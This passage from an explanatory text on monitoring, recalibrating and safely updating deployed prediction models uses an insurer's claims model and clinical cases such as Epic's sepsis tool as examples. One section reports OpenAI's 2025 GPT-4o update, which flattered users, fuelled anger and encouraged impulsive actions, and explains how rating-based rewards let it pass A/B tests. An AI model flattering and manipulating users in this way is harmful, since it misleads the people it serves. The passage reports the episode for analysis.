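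The method needs true labels, though they can arrive late. If the error rate keeps changing, the guarantee covers the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late rise. After 200 days at 10%, an increase to 20% would take another 200 days to bring that average to 15%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point, but this gives a weaker guarantee, like CUSUM's.

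### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales apply the betting idea to the ranked scores from conformal prediction, where a higher score means the model did worse. The conformal p-value of a new claim, $p$, is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A gambler who expects unusually high scores multiplies her money by $1-(p-0.5)$, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6.

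These bets can win on any change that affects the ranks, including a harmless one. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble current ones. After the hailstorm, each earlier roof claim would get a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and each car claim $0.5/0.8=0.625$. If the model still handles each type as well as before, the weighted p-values remain evenly spread and no alarm sounds. WATCH learns the weights from the inputs as they arrive, and runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. The two together suggest a cause:

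| Weighted test | Input test | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Alarm | Mild change in inputs |
| Alarm | Alarm | Change in inputs too large for the weights to correct |
| Alarm | No alarm | Changed relation between inputs and outcomes |

On medical-spending data with a harmless change in inputs, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms but the weighted one didn't. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same 1% limit on false alarms.

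The ordinary martingale was equally fast, so the weighting doesn't explain that speed. WATCH's lead also shrank when Prinster and colleagues instead required an average gap of 20,000 cases between false alarms. WATCH then took 102 to 156 cases, while the version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method that updates after every case took 111 to 193. On one dataset, there was practically no difference between them.

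The diagnosis can be wrong when two changes happen at once. If a hailstorm brings both more roof claims and more claims for invented damage, both tests may raise an alarm, and the insurer would conclude that only the mix of claims had changed. The theory in early versions of the paper also left out a condition that makes successive p-values independent, but Prinster and colleagues report that their practical method meets this condition and that their experimental results still hold.

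### Separate tests for data and performance

Only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with two kinds of statistical test. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ as the distributions of the data before and after deployment, $M_0$ and $M_1$ as the model's performance, and $\tau$ as the largest acceptable drop, the two null hypotheses are

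$$p_0=p_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_0-M_1\le\tau$$

Tracking changes in inputs separately from changes in error rates keeps staff from treating every change in patients as a model failure. In the proposed sequence, a significant change in the data leads to a performance test, and a drop in performance leads to a search for the affected patients.

Another test compares the joint distribution of inputs and correctness, which can reveal changes that don't affect average accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5% on car claims and falls from 70% to 60% on roof claims, the insurer's overall accuracy stays at 90%. The test would need enough labelled roof claims to detect the drop.

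Checking performance only after a data test finds a change is risky for an operator with few labels. One of the proposed tests includes outcomes and could detect the effect of a gutter clause, but an operator without labels could run only the test on inputs. If that test found no change, the operator might never discover the new errors. The insurer should audit claims every day, whether or not the inputs have changed.

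Dolin and colleagues prefer two-sample tests to conformal methods, partly because exchangeability rarely holds in hospitals and partly because conformal methods don't distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. WATCH partly addresses the second objection. The two-sample tests assume that cases within each period are independent, an assumption that disease outbreaks can violate, and ordinary versions lose their guaranteed limit on false alarms when staff repeat them. Dolin and colleagues suggest sequential checks, but as a way to reduce the number of labels needed. They limit their proposal to predictive models and leave monitoring of language models to future work.

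### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence while the labels are still missing. The simplest averages the stated probabilities:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

If the insurer's corrected probabilities are 95% for 800 claims and 70% for 200, its estimated accuracy is 90%. If a storm leaves 500 claims in each group, the estimate falls to 82.5%. Confidence-based performance estimation extends this to each type of error. An approval with a 95% chance of being right counts as 0.95 of a correct approval and 0.05 of a wrong one. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) adds up such fractions to estimate how well a classifier identifies objects in the sky when nobody has confirmed what they are.

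The probabilities have to be calibrated on the new cases, not just the old ones. If a hailstorm cut accuracy to 82.5%, the estimated accuracy of the model that gives every claim 90% would still be 90%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing confidence-based estimates also generalise poorly to imbalanced data, where some classes are rare, as is common in medical imaging. It corrects confidence separately for each class.

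Other methods don't need calibrated probabilities. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one that estimates the new accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. Suppose the insurer's uncorrected probabilities are 98% and 70%. If the groups change from 800 and 200 claims to 500 each, average confidence falls from 92.4% to 84%. The estimated accuracy is $90-8.4=81.6\%$, close to the true 82.5%.

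Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence:

1. Take 1,000 settled claims, of which the model got 100 wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that 100 of the claims fall below, for example 72%.
3. Count the new claims below 72%. If there are 160 in 1,000, the estimated error rate is 16%.

The method assumes only that the share of claims below 72% continues to match the error rate. The 100 claims below the threshold needn't be the 100 wrong ones. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But its assumption can also fail if the gutter clause makes confident approvals wrong, because no more claims fall below 72% and so the estimate doesn't change.

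Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating a model's accuracy without new labels can work under every kind of change. Without further assumptions, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine the accuracy only if they determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes, $p(y\mid x)$. For example, if the same files could be valid under one policy and invalid under another, a method without labels gives the same estimate for both policies and is wrong for at least one.

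An insurer can't work out a model's new accuracy from unlabelled claims even if it knows that the change is one of two simple kinds. Suppose half of past claims were valid. Photographs showed clear damage in 90% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones, and the model approves exactly the claims with clear damage. Its accuracy is 80%. The share of claims with clear damage then rises from 60% to 78%. If a claim with a given photograph is as likely to be valid as before, accuracy is now about 78%. If valid claims have become more common, but valid and invalid claims each look the same as before, accuracy is 86%. The insurer would see identical files in both cases. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) likewise treats estimating performance without labels as feasible only with added constraints on the change.

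A small number of true labels can correct an automated estimate. The insurer could have an LLM judge assess all 1,000 daily decisions, use the 50 audits to measure the judge's average mistake, and subtract that from the judge's estimate. If the judge were wrong on 4% of claims, the result would be about as precise as auditing 100 claims. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea of combining predictions with true labels in a sequential test for harmful shifts that keeps the limit on false alarms.

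### Epic's sepsis model

Drift tests compare the present with the past, so they can't reveal that a model performed poorly from the start. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, less than twice the base rate of 7%.

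Part of the gap came from differences in the outcome labels. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered less meaningful. The study therefore doesn't show that the model got worse over time.

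Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four systems, better than the first version at every site. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms, so each hospital has to set the threshold with its own labeled data.

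### How often models get worse

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets and found that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date without retraining, and repeated this thousands of times. They measured decline by dividing the later squared error by the error at training time. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly.

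The 91% figure can't be applied to deployed AI systems in general. The datasets included 15 airports, 11 stocks and four outpatient facilities, so many of them involved the same kind of problem. All the models predicted quantities such as flight delays or share prices, and none was a language model. Vela and colleagues also give no minimum rise in error for the 91%, so it may include both small and severe declines.

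They argue that this "AI aging" is separate from data drift, because one model could fail on data that another handled well for years. That comparison shows that models differ in their sensitivity to change, but not that a model can age when the data stay the same. A fixed model's expected error stays constant if its cases keep coming from the same distribution, so lasting increases in error point to changes in the data, even if plots of the predicted quantity look stable.

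Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle, including in airport and patient data with no visible seasonal pattern. An insurer that based its normal error rate on summer data could get an alarm every winter. Once it has enough data, it should compare each season's audits with those from the same season a year earlier.

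## Updating a system already in use

Once tests show that a system has got worse, the insurer has to choose a remedy. It can recalibrate the stated probabilities, change the model's instructions or reference documents, retrain the model, replace it, or roll back to an earlier version. The pattern of errors narrows the choice:

| Evidence | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Confidence still ranks claims well, but the probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate |
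| Errors cluster in claims affected by a new rule or fact | Change the instructions or reference documents |
| The same evidence now predicts different outcomes, and many new labels are available | Retrain |
| Accuracy on settled test claims fell just after a version change | Roll back |
| The model makes errors even when it has all the facts | Replace |

After the gutter clause takes effect, recalibration would lower the model's confidence in its approvals, but the model would still approve claims that the policy no longer covers. Adding the clause to the instructions corrects the decisions, and staff can do it beforehand because it needs no outcome labels. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, call this preemptive maintenance. They recommend combining it with automatic monitoring for changes nobody foresaw, and treating user complaints,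 which hospitals have long relied on, as a last resort.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, likewise suggest putting new facts into reference documents or stored memory first, because an operator can correct or delete an entry without retraining. They would change a model's weights later, and only for patterns that prove stable. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its advice suits operators who rent a model and can't retrain it. Operators who can retrain should first find out what went wrong. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes retraining as an option after such an investigation, not an automatic response to every shift.

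### The smallest sufficient update

The best long-run evidence on updating comes from clinical prediction models, because hospitals keep records of outcomes for years, though most of these models are far smaller than a language model. Davis and colleagues, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), built seven models from admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from nine later years. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they overstated the risk. The overstatement grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and neural network. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

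The same paper gives a more extreme case, EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001 its average predicted risk in Britain and Ireland was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

If a model still ranks cases well, an operator can often repair it by fitting only the shift from Platt scaling, or the shift and the multiplier. A full refit estimates every number in the model again. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested these options on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it on 2007–2009 data and simulated an update every quarter from 2010 to 2015:

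| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Shift and multiplier | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Full refit, latest quarter only | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |
| Full refit, latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's data was no better than leaving it alone. A quarter contained about 60 deaths, or four for each number the refit had to estimate, so the refitted model learned a lot of noise. Eight quarters of data fixed the noise problem, but the refit still only matched the one-number correction.

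Two features of the study limit what the insurer can learn from it. First, the model was weak, even after recalibration. About 13.2% of the later patients died, and predicting a 13.2% risk for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115. The recalibrated model's score was only about 2% better. Second, the simulation updated the model with the one-year survival of patients who had received their transplants only a quarter earlier. A real hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes, so its updates would have relied on older data.

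An operator can choose the type of update by running statistical tests on the new data. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models* (Vergouwe et al., 2017) describes a method that first tests whether a full refit fits the new data significantly better than the original model. If it doesn't, the operator keeps the original. If it does, the operator tests the refit against the one-number shift, then against the shift and multiplier, and stops at the simplest version that the refit doesn't significantly outperform. In one of the paper's examples, the refit beat the original model but overfitted, and the procedure selected the shift. The tests don't always prevent overfitting, though. On the transplant data, the procedure updated the model 12 times, selected a full refit for five of those updates, and had a Brier score of 0.116.

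*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that recommends how to update a model and also works for neural networks and random forests. In simulations, the test generally recommended the update that matched the kind of change: little or no correction when only the mix of patients changed, a shift in the predictions when outcome rates changed, and a refit when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. On real admissions with few new cases, it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results justified. A follow-up, *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020), found that the test mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and that this gave better-calibrated predictions than annual refitting or no updates.

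Frequent retraining can work well where data are plentiful. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years at a children's hospital in Perth with about 187 emergency visits a day. Their model predicts which children the hospital will admit, and summing the probabilities gives the number of beds needed. The forecast was off by an average of 2.6 beds a day with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with annual and 7.7 with none. Without retraining, the average error had reached 10.6 beds by 2024.

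The unchanged model's AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. This suggests that recalibration alone might have removed most of the bed error, but Williams and colleagues compared only retraining schedules.

### Weighing old beliefs against new data

Every update has to decide how much weight the new data deserve. Weather services face this problem several times a day, when they combine the latest forecast with incoming observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They call this data assimilation. For a single temperature, let $P$ be the variance of the forecast's error and $R$ the variance of the measurement's error. The Kalman gain $K$ determines how far the estimate moves from the forecast towards the measurement:

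$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}\qquad\qquad \text{estimate}=\text{forecast}+K\,(\text{measurement}-\text{forecast})$$

Suppose the forecast is 20 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 23 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. Then $P=4$, $R=1$ and $K=0.8$, so the new estimate is 22.4 °C. Its error variance is $(1-K)P=0.8$, smaller than either source's.

The forecast's variance has to grow again before the next measurement, because the atmosphere changes and the model is imperfect. If a weather service left out that growth, $P$ would shrink with every measurement, $K$ would approach zero and new observations would eventually have almost no effect on the forecast. Real systems apply the same principle to many millions of variables. They also use the correlations between forecast errors, so a thermometer reading in one town can correct the estimate for the next town.

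The insurer can treat its error rate the same way. Suppose it believes the rate is about 10%, as confidently as if 100 earlier audits had found 10 errors and 90 correct decisions. A Beta(10, 90) distribution expresses this belief. If the next 100 audits find 16 errors, the insurer adds the counts and gets Beta(26, 174), with a mean of $26/200=13\%$.

If the insurer thinks the old evidence may be out of date, it can halve the weight of that evidence before adding the new counts. The prior becomes Beta(5, 45), and the new estimate is $21/150=14\%$. In both cases the estimate moves a fraction of the way from 10% to the observed 16%, and this fraction works like a Kalman gain. It is $100/200$ with the full prior and $100/150$ with the halved one.

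An operator can apply such a discount every day. The table assumes 50 audits a day and a normal error rate of 10%. The last column shows how long the estimate takes to reflect half of a sudden, lasting rise.

| Old weight kept each day | Total weight, in audits | Chance error (one standard error) | Days to reflect half of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2.4 points | 1 |
| 90% | 500 | 1.0 points | 7 |
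| 98% | 2,500 | 0.4 points | 35 |

An insurer that keeps only 50% of the weight on earlier audits each day will often see its estimate of the error rate jump by two or three points when the true rate hasn't changed, and may recalibrate in response to noise. An insurer that keeps 98% will still estimate 12% five weeks after the true rate has risen to 14%, while the model makes 40 extra errors a day. The insurer can choose a discount by testing which one would have best predicted the next day's errors in past audits.

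Clinical studies show that a model's calibration can suffer whether or not it is updated. In simulations reported in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method left the model worse calibrated than not updating when the event rate stayed constant. When event rates changed, the calibration of the unchanged model worsened at each step. A prior has the most influence when new data are scarce, and *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites an analysis in which Bayesian updating seemed to improve accuracy more in small samples.

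Hospitals that used a Covid-19 survival model faced a fast-changing disease. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked the model's calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and updated the model only if the average calibration error exceeded 3 points. All the updating methods it tried helped, and a simple shift did almost as well as a shift with a multiplier.

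A uniform discount also underweights old evidence that is still good. The gutter clause doesn't affect car claims, so the insurer should discount only its earlier gutter claims. If it retrains on only the latest three months of claims, it may also lose every example of hail damage just before the next hail season.

### Negative flips

An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce many new mistakes. Suppose an update raises the insurer's accuracy from 90% to 92%. It might do so by correcting 20 of the 100 daily errors and changing nothing else. Or it might correct 50 errors and introduce 30 negative flips, which are errors on claims that the old version decided correctly. Either way, the insurer has 80 errors a day, but in the second case 30 of them are new.

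The number of flips depends on how similar the two versions' mistakes are. If their errors were independent, the update would correct 92 claims and introduce errors in 72 others. A model from another provider is therefore likely to cause more negative flips than a small revision of the current one, even if both replacements are 92% accurate.

Abbas and colleagues suggest reporting the share of requests for which an update changes the outcome. In the example with 50 corrections and 30 negative flips, that share is 8%. An update with 80 negative flips and no corrections would give the same share, so the measure is useful for showing staff which cases to inspect, not for judging whether the update is an improvement.

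In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such regressions across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each three to five times. Functions for database queries and logins mostly kept working from model to model, but tasks that required a strict output format were less stable. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers of data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. Software that reads a model's output directly could fail after any of these changes.

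The test is too small to show how common regressions are. Chishti and colleagues ran it by hand through Claude's web interface, which adds its own instructions, and they don't report overall scores to compare the failures with. They also suspect an undisclosed change because one function passed its tests with Sonnet 4 on one day and failed the next. But in their repeated runs, identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so chance could also explain the different results.

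### Testing and releasing an update

The settled claims that the insurer resubmits to detect provider changes can also serve as a regression test, which checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. Chishti and colleagues propose grouping the cases by risk and setting a separate pass mark for each group, so that a gain in one group can't offset a loss in another. In their example, a new version must score at least 95% on complex code, format its output perfectly every time, and produce no security violations.

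A perfect score is hard to reach for a system whose outputs vary randomly. If a model formats its output correctly 99% of the time, it will pass all 150 format checks on only 22% of attempts. An operator who retries until the model passes learns almost nothing from the pass. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and left the statistics as an open problem.

Shadow running tests an update on live cases. The new version decides every claim alongside the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. When the two versions disagree about whether to approve a claim, exactly one of them is right, so staff can compare their accuracy by reviewing only the disagreements. The example above has 80 disagreements a day. If staff reviewed 100 of them over two days, they would find the new version right in about 62, which is unlikely to be chance. Random audits of 50 claims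 a day would take about 25 days to find 100 disagreements.

Running an update in shadow mode roughly doubles the cost of running the model, and it can't test anything that depends on a decision taking effect. Claimants can't appeal a shadow decision, and a shadow agent mustn't issue real payments. A staged release can test these effects because the update first decides a small random share of real cases. Suppose the system handles 1,000 claims a day and an undetected fault in the update reduces accuracy from 90% to 80%. Releasing the update to 10% of claims would cause ten extra errors a day instead of 100. If staff audited all 100 claims the update decided each day, the standard error of the daily accuracy estimate would be 4 percentage points, so they would probably notice the drop within a day or two.

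If the update fails, the operator rolls it back. This requires the old model and its instructions, recalibration curve and conformal threshold. An insurer that rents its model also depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Rollback doesn't recall letters the faulty version has already sent. Nor does it help when the world has changed, because the old version handles the gutter clause no better than the new one.

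### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

Most of the evidence favoured release. Scores on OpenAI's test sets generally looked good, including those for behaviour. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives a small random group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed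 the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. It measured preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on the same kind of rating, which can favour agreeable answers. The update was therefore likely to get good ratings in the test whether or not it was better for users, much as a recalibration curve looks good on the claims used to fit it. The experts' impressions didn't come from those ratings, which is a reason to give them more weight, even though they were vague.

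OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes measurements that would let outsiders test it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, provided that OpenAI was looking at signals other than user approval.

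OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. Similarly, an insurer could let experienced claims staff delay an update until someone has investigated their concern.

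### When a model changes its own data

User ratings shaped GPT-4o, and the model's answers in turn shaped the ratings. Similar loops arise whenever a prediction affects what happens. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this a mathematical form. Let $\theta$ be a model's settings, $\ell$ its loss and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of cases when that model is in use. Each retraining uses data that the previous version influenced:

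$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Suppose 30% of phone-screen claims would be fraudulent if nobody checked them. Staff check more when the model predicts a higher risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk reduces fraud by half a point. If the model predicts 30%, only 15% of claims are fraudulent. After retraining on those claims, it predicts 15%, staff check less, and fraud rises to 22.5%. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the fraud rate both settle at 20%. But if each point of predicted risk reduced fraud by 1.2 points, the predictions would alternate between 30% and zero and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

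The value it settles on may not be the best one. In the first example, stating 20% gives a Brier score of 0.160. Stating 27.5% would bring fraud down to about 16% and give a better score, 0.149, even though the stated probability would be 11 points too high. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a model can also improve its score by making outcomes easier to predict.

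In medicine, a model's predictions can prompt treatment that prevents the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and early treatment halves that risk. Only 20 of them develop sepsis, so the model appears to overestimate risk badly. If the hospital retrains it on these outcomes, the model will assign similar patients a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating such patients early, and 40 in 100 will develop sepsis. Some of EuroSCORE's overprediction could likewise reflect better care, but the outcomes alone can't show how much.

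Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such loops with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. HealthDay (2023) reported that, after retraining, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Vaid and colleagues found no updating approach that maintained performance in every case.

The insurer's labels have a similar weakness because they depend partly on appeals. If the model refuses a valid claim and the claimant does not appeal, the refusal looks correct. Retraining on such labels would teach the model to refuse more claims of that kind. Random audits avoid this if staff judge each claim before they see the model's decision.

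A more general remedy is a randomised holdout, a small random group of cases that the model doesn't influence. The insurer could have staff decide 20 random claims a day without the model. This would be little burden to anyone but the insurer. But if the hospital withheld the model's alerts for 100 high-risk patients, and staff didn't notice their risk without them, about 20 more of those patients would develop sepsis than with the alerts. That is hard to justify once doctors know the alerts work.

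Hospitals have less harmful options, but each provides less evidence. A hospital can introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison. It can randomly withhold alerts only for patients near the treatment threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, but this reveals little about patients at high risk. It can also record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. This needs no holdout, but the estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

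### Change plans approved in advance

Many organisations adopt a model without deciding how they will update it. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found signs of this even among clinical models that hospitals had put into use. Medical device manufacturers in the United States have a reason to plan ahead. A significant change to an authorised device ordinarily requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

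In guidance finalised for AI devices in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first lists the specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data and retraining methods, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination. OpenAI believes its GPT-4o update went wrong because of how its changes combined. The changes in an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, and an update that fails its tests can't be released under the plan.

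The insurer could write a similar plan. Staff might refit the recalibration curve every month without further approval, as long as the new curve gives a better Brier score on claims not used to fit it. A new model version might need a shadow run, with a limit on negative flips for each claim type. But such a plan binds only the people who agree to it, so an insurer that rents its model would still need to test for the provider's changes.

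## Acting on a stated probability

A calibrated probability helps the insurer only if it changes what staff do with a claim. Weather economics offers a simple rule for this choice, the cost–loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), the paper behind Google DeepMind's weather ensemble, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Allan Murphy in 1977. Suppose a road manager can pay a cost $C$ to salt a road. If she doesn't and the road freezes, she suffers a loss $L$. With a probability $p$ of ice, her expected expense is $C$ with salt and $pL$ without it, so salting is cheaper when

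$$pL>C,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Two managers with the same forecast can therefore be right to act differently. If the chance of ice is 10%, a manager with a cost–loss ratio of 5% should salt and one with a ratio of 20% shouldn't. If both followed the same yes-or-no warning, one of them would make the wrong choice.

Suppose the insurer's precaution, a staff review, costs 5 dollars per claim and a wrong decision costs 150 dollars. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 3.3%. The model states a 2% chance of error for the 800 claims a day in its confident group, which implies an expected loss of 3 dollars per claim, so the insurer doesn't review them. Their true error rate is 5%, which makes the expected loss 7.50 dollars. Reviewing them would save 2.50 dollars per claim, or 2,000 dollars a day, if reviewers caught every error. When errors are very rare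 and very costly, the threshold can be too low for ordinary samples to show whether the error rate exceeds it.

This miscalibration costs the insurer money only because the threshold lies between the stated rate and the true one. The insurer would review these claims anyway if the threshold were 1%, and would be right not to review them if it were 10%.

### What the forecast is worth

Forecasters measure the benefit of acting on a forecast by its relative economic value:

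$$V=\frac{E_{\text{base}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{base}}$ is the expense of the best fixed policy, which either always or never takes the precaution, and $E_{\text{perfect}}$ is the expense with perfect foresight. For the insurer's 1,000 daily claims, again with perfect reviewers:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Daily expense (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
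| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Follow the stated probabilities | 200 | 40 | 7,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Review only wrong decisions (perfect foresight) | 100 | 0 | 500 |

The stated probabilities have a value of −0.44, so the insurer would do better to ignore them and review every claim. Correcting 0.98 to 0.95 raises the value only to zero, because both groups are then above the threshold and staff review all the claims. If a review cost 15 dollars, the threshold would be 10%, and the same probabilities would have a value of 0.44.

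Published values may not show this kind of loss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on six-hour rain forecasts, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both report the highest value across all the probability thresholds tested. By that measure, the insurer's uncorrected probabilities would score zero instead of −0.44. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses the cost–loss ratio as the threshold, so miscalibration lowers the result.

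An operator can also skip recalibration and choose the threshold that would have cost least in the past. Ken Mylne of the UK Met Office proposed this in *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value*. The insurer would find that it should review claims with a stated error rate of 2%. But it would need outcome labels, as it does for recalibration, and would have to repeat the search whenever the cost of a review changed. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a threshold chosen this way can do worse on later forecasts if conditions change or the past sample was small.

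### Abstention and risk–coverage curves

When the insurer sends a claim to staff, the model abstains, and the insurer defers the decision to a person. A risk–coverage curve shows what abstention achieves. Coverage here means the share of cases that the model decides alone, which is a different quantity from the coverage of a prediction set. Risk is the error rate among those cases. If the insurer sends its least confident claims to staff first, the curve has these points:

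| Claims sent to staff | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 70 | 7.8% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 500 | 50% | 25 | 5% |

Sending claims at random would leave the risk at 10% throughout, so the fall to 5% comes from the model's resolution. Below 80% coverage, the curve is flat because all the remaining claims have the same stated probability.

The curve depends only on the order of the claims. If staff have time for exactly 200 reviews a day, the insurer sends them the 200 claims with the lowest confidence, and these are the same claims whether the model assigns 0.98 or 0.95 to the others. A good ranking is therefore enough for a fixed number of reviews. But to decide whether a 201st review would save more than it costs, the insurer needs a calibrated probability to compare with 3.3%.

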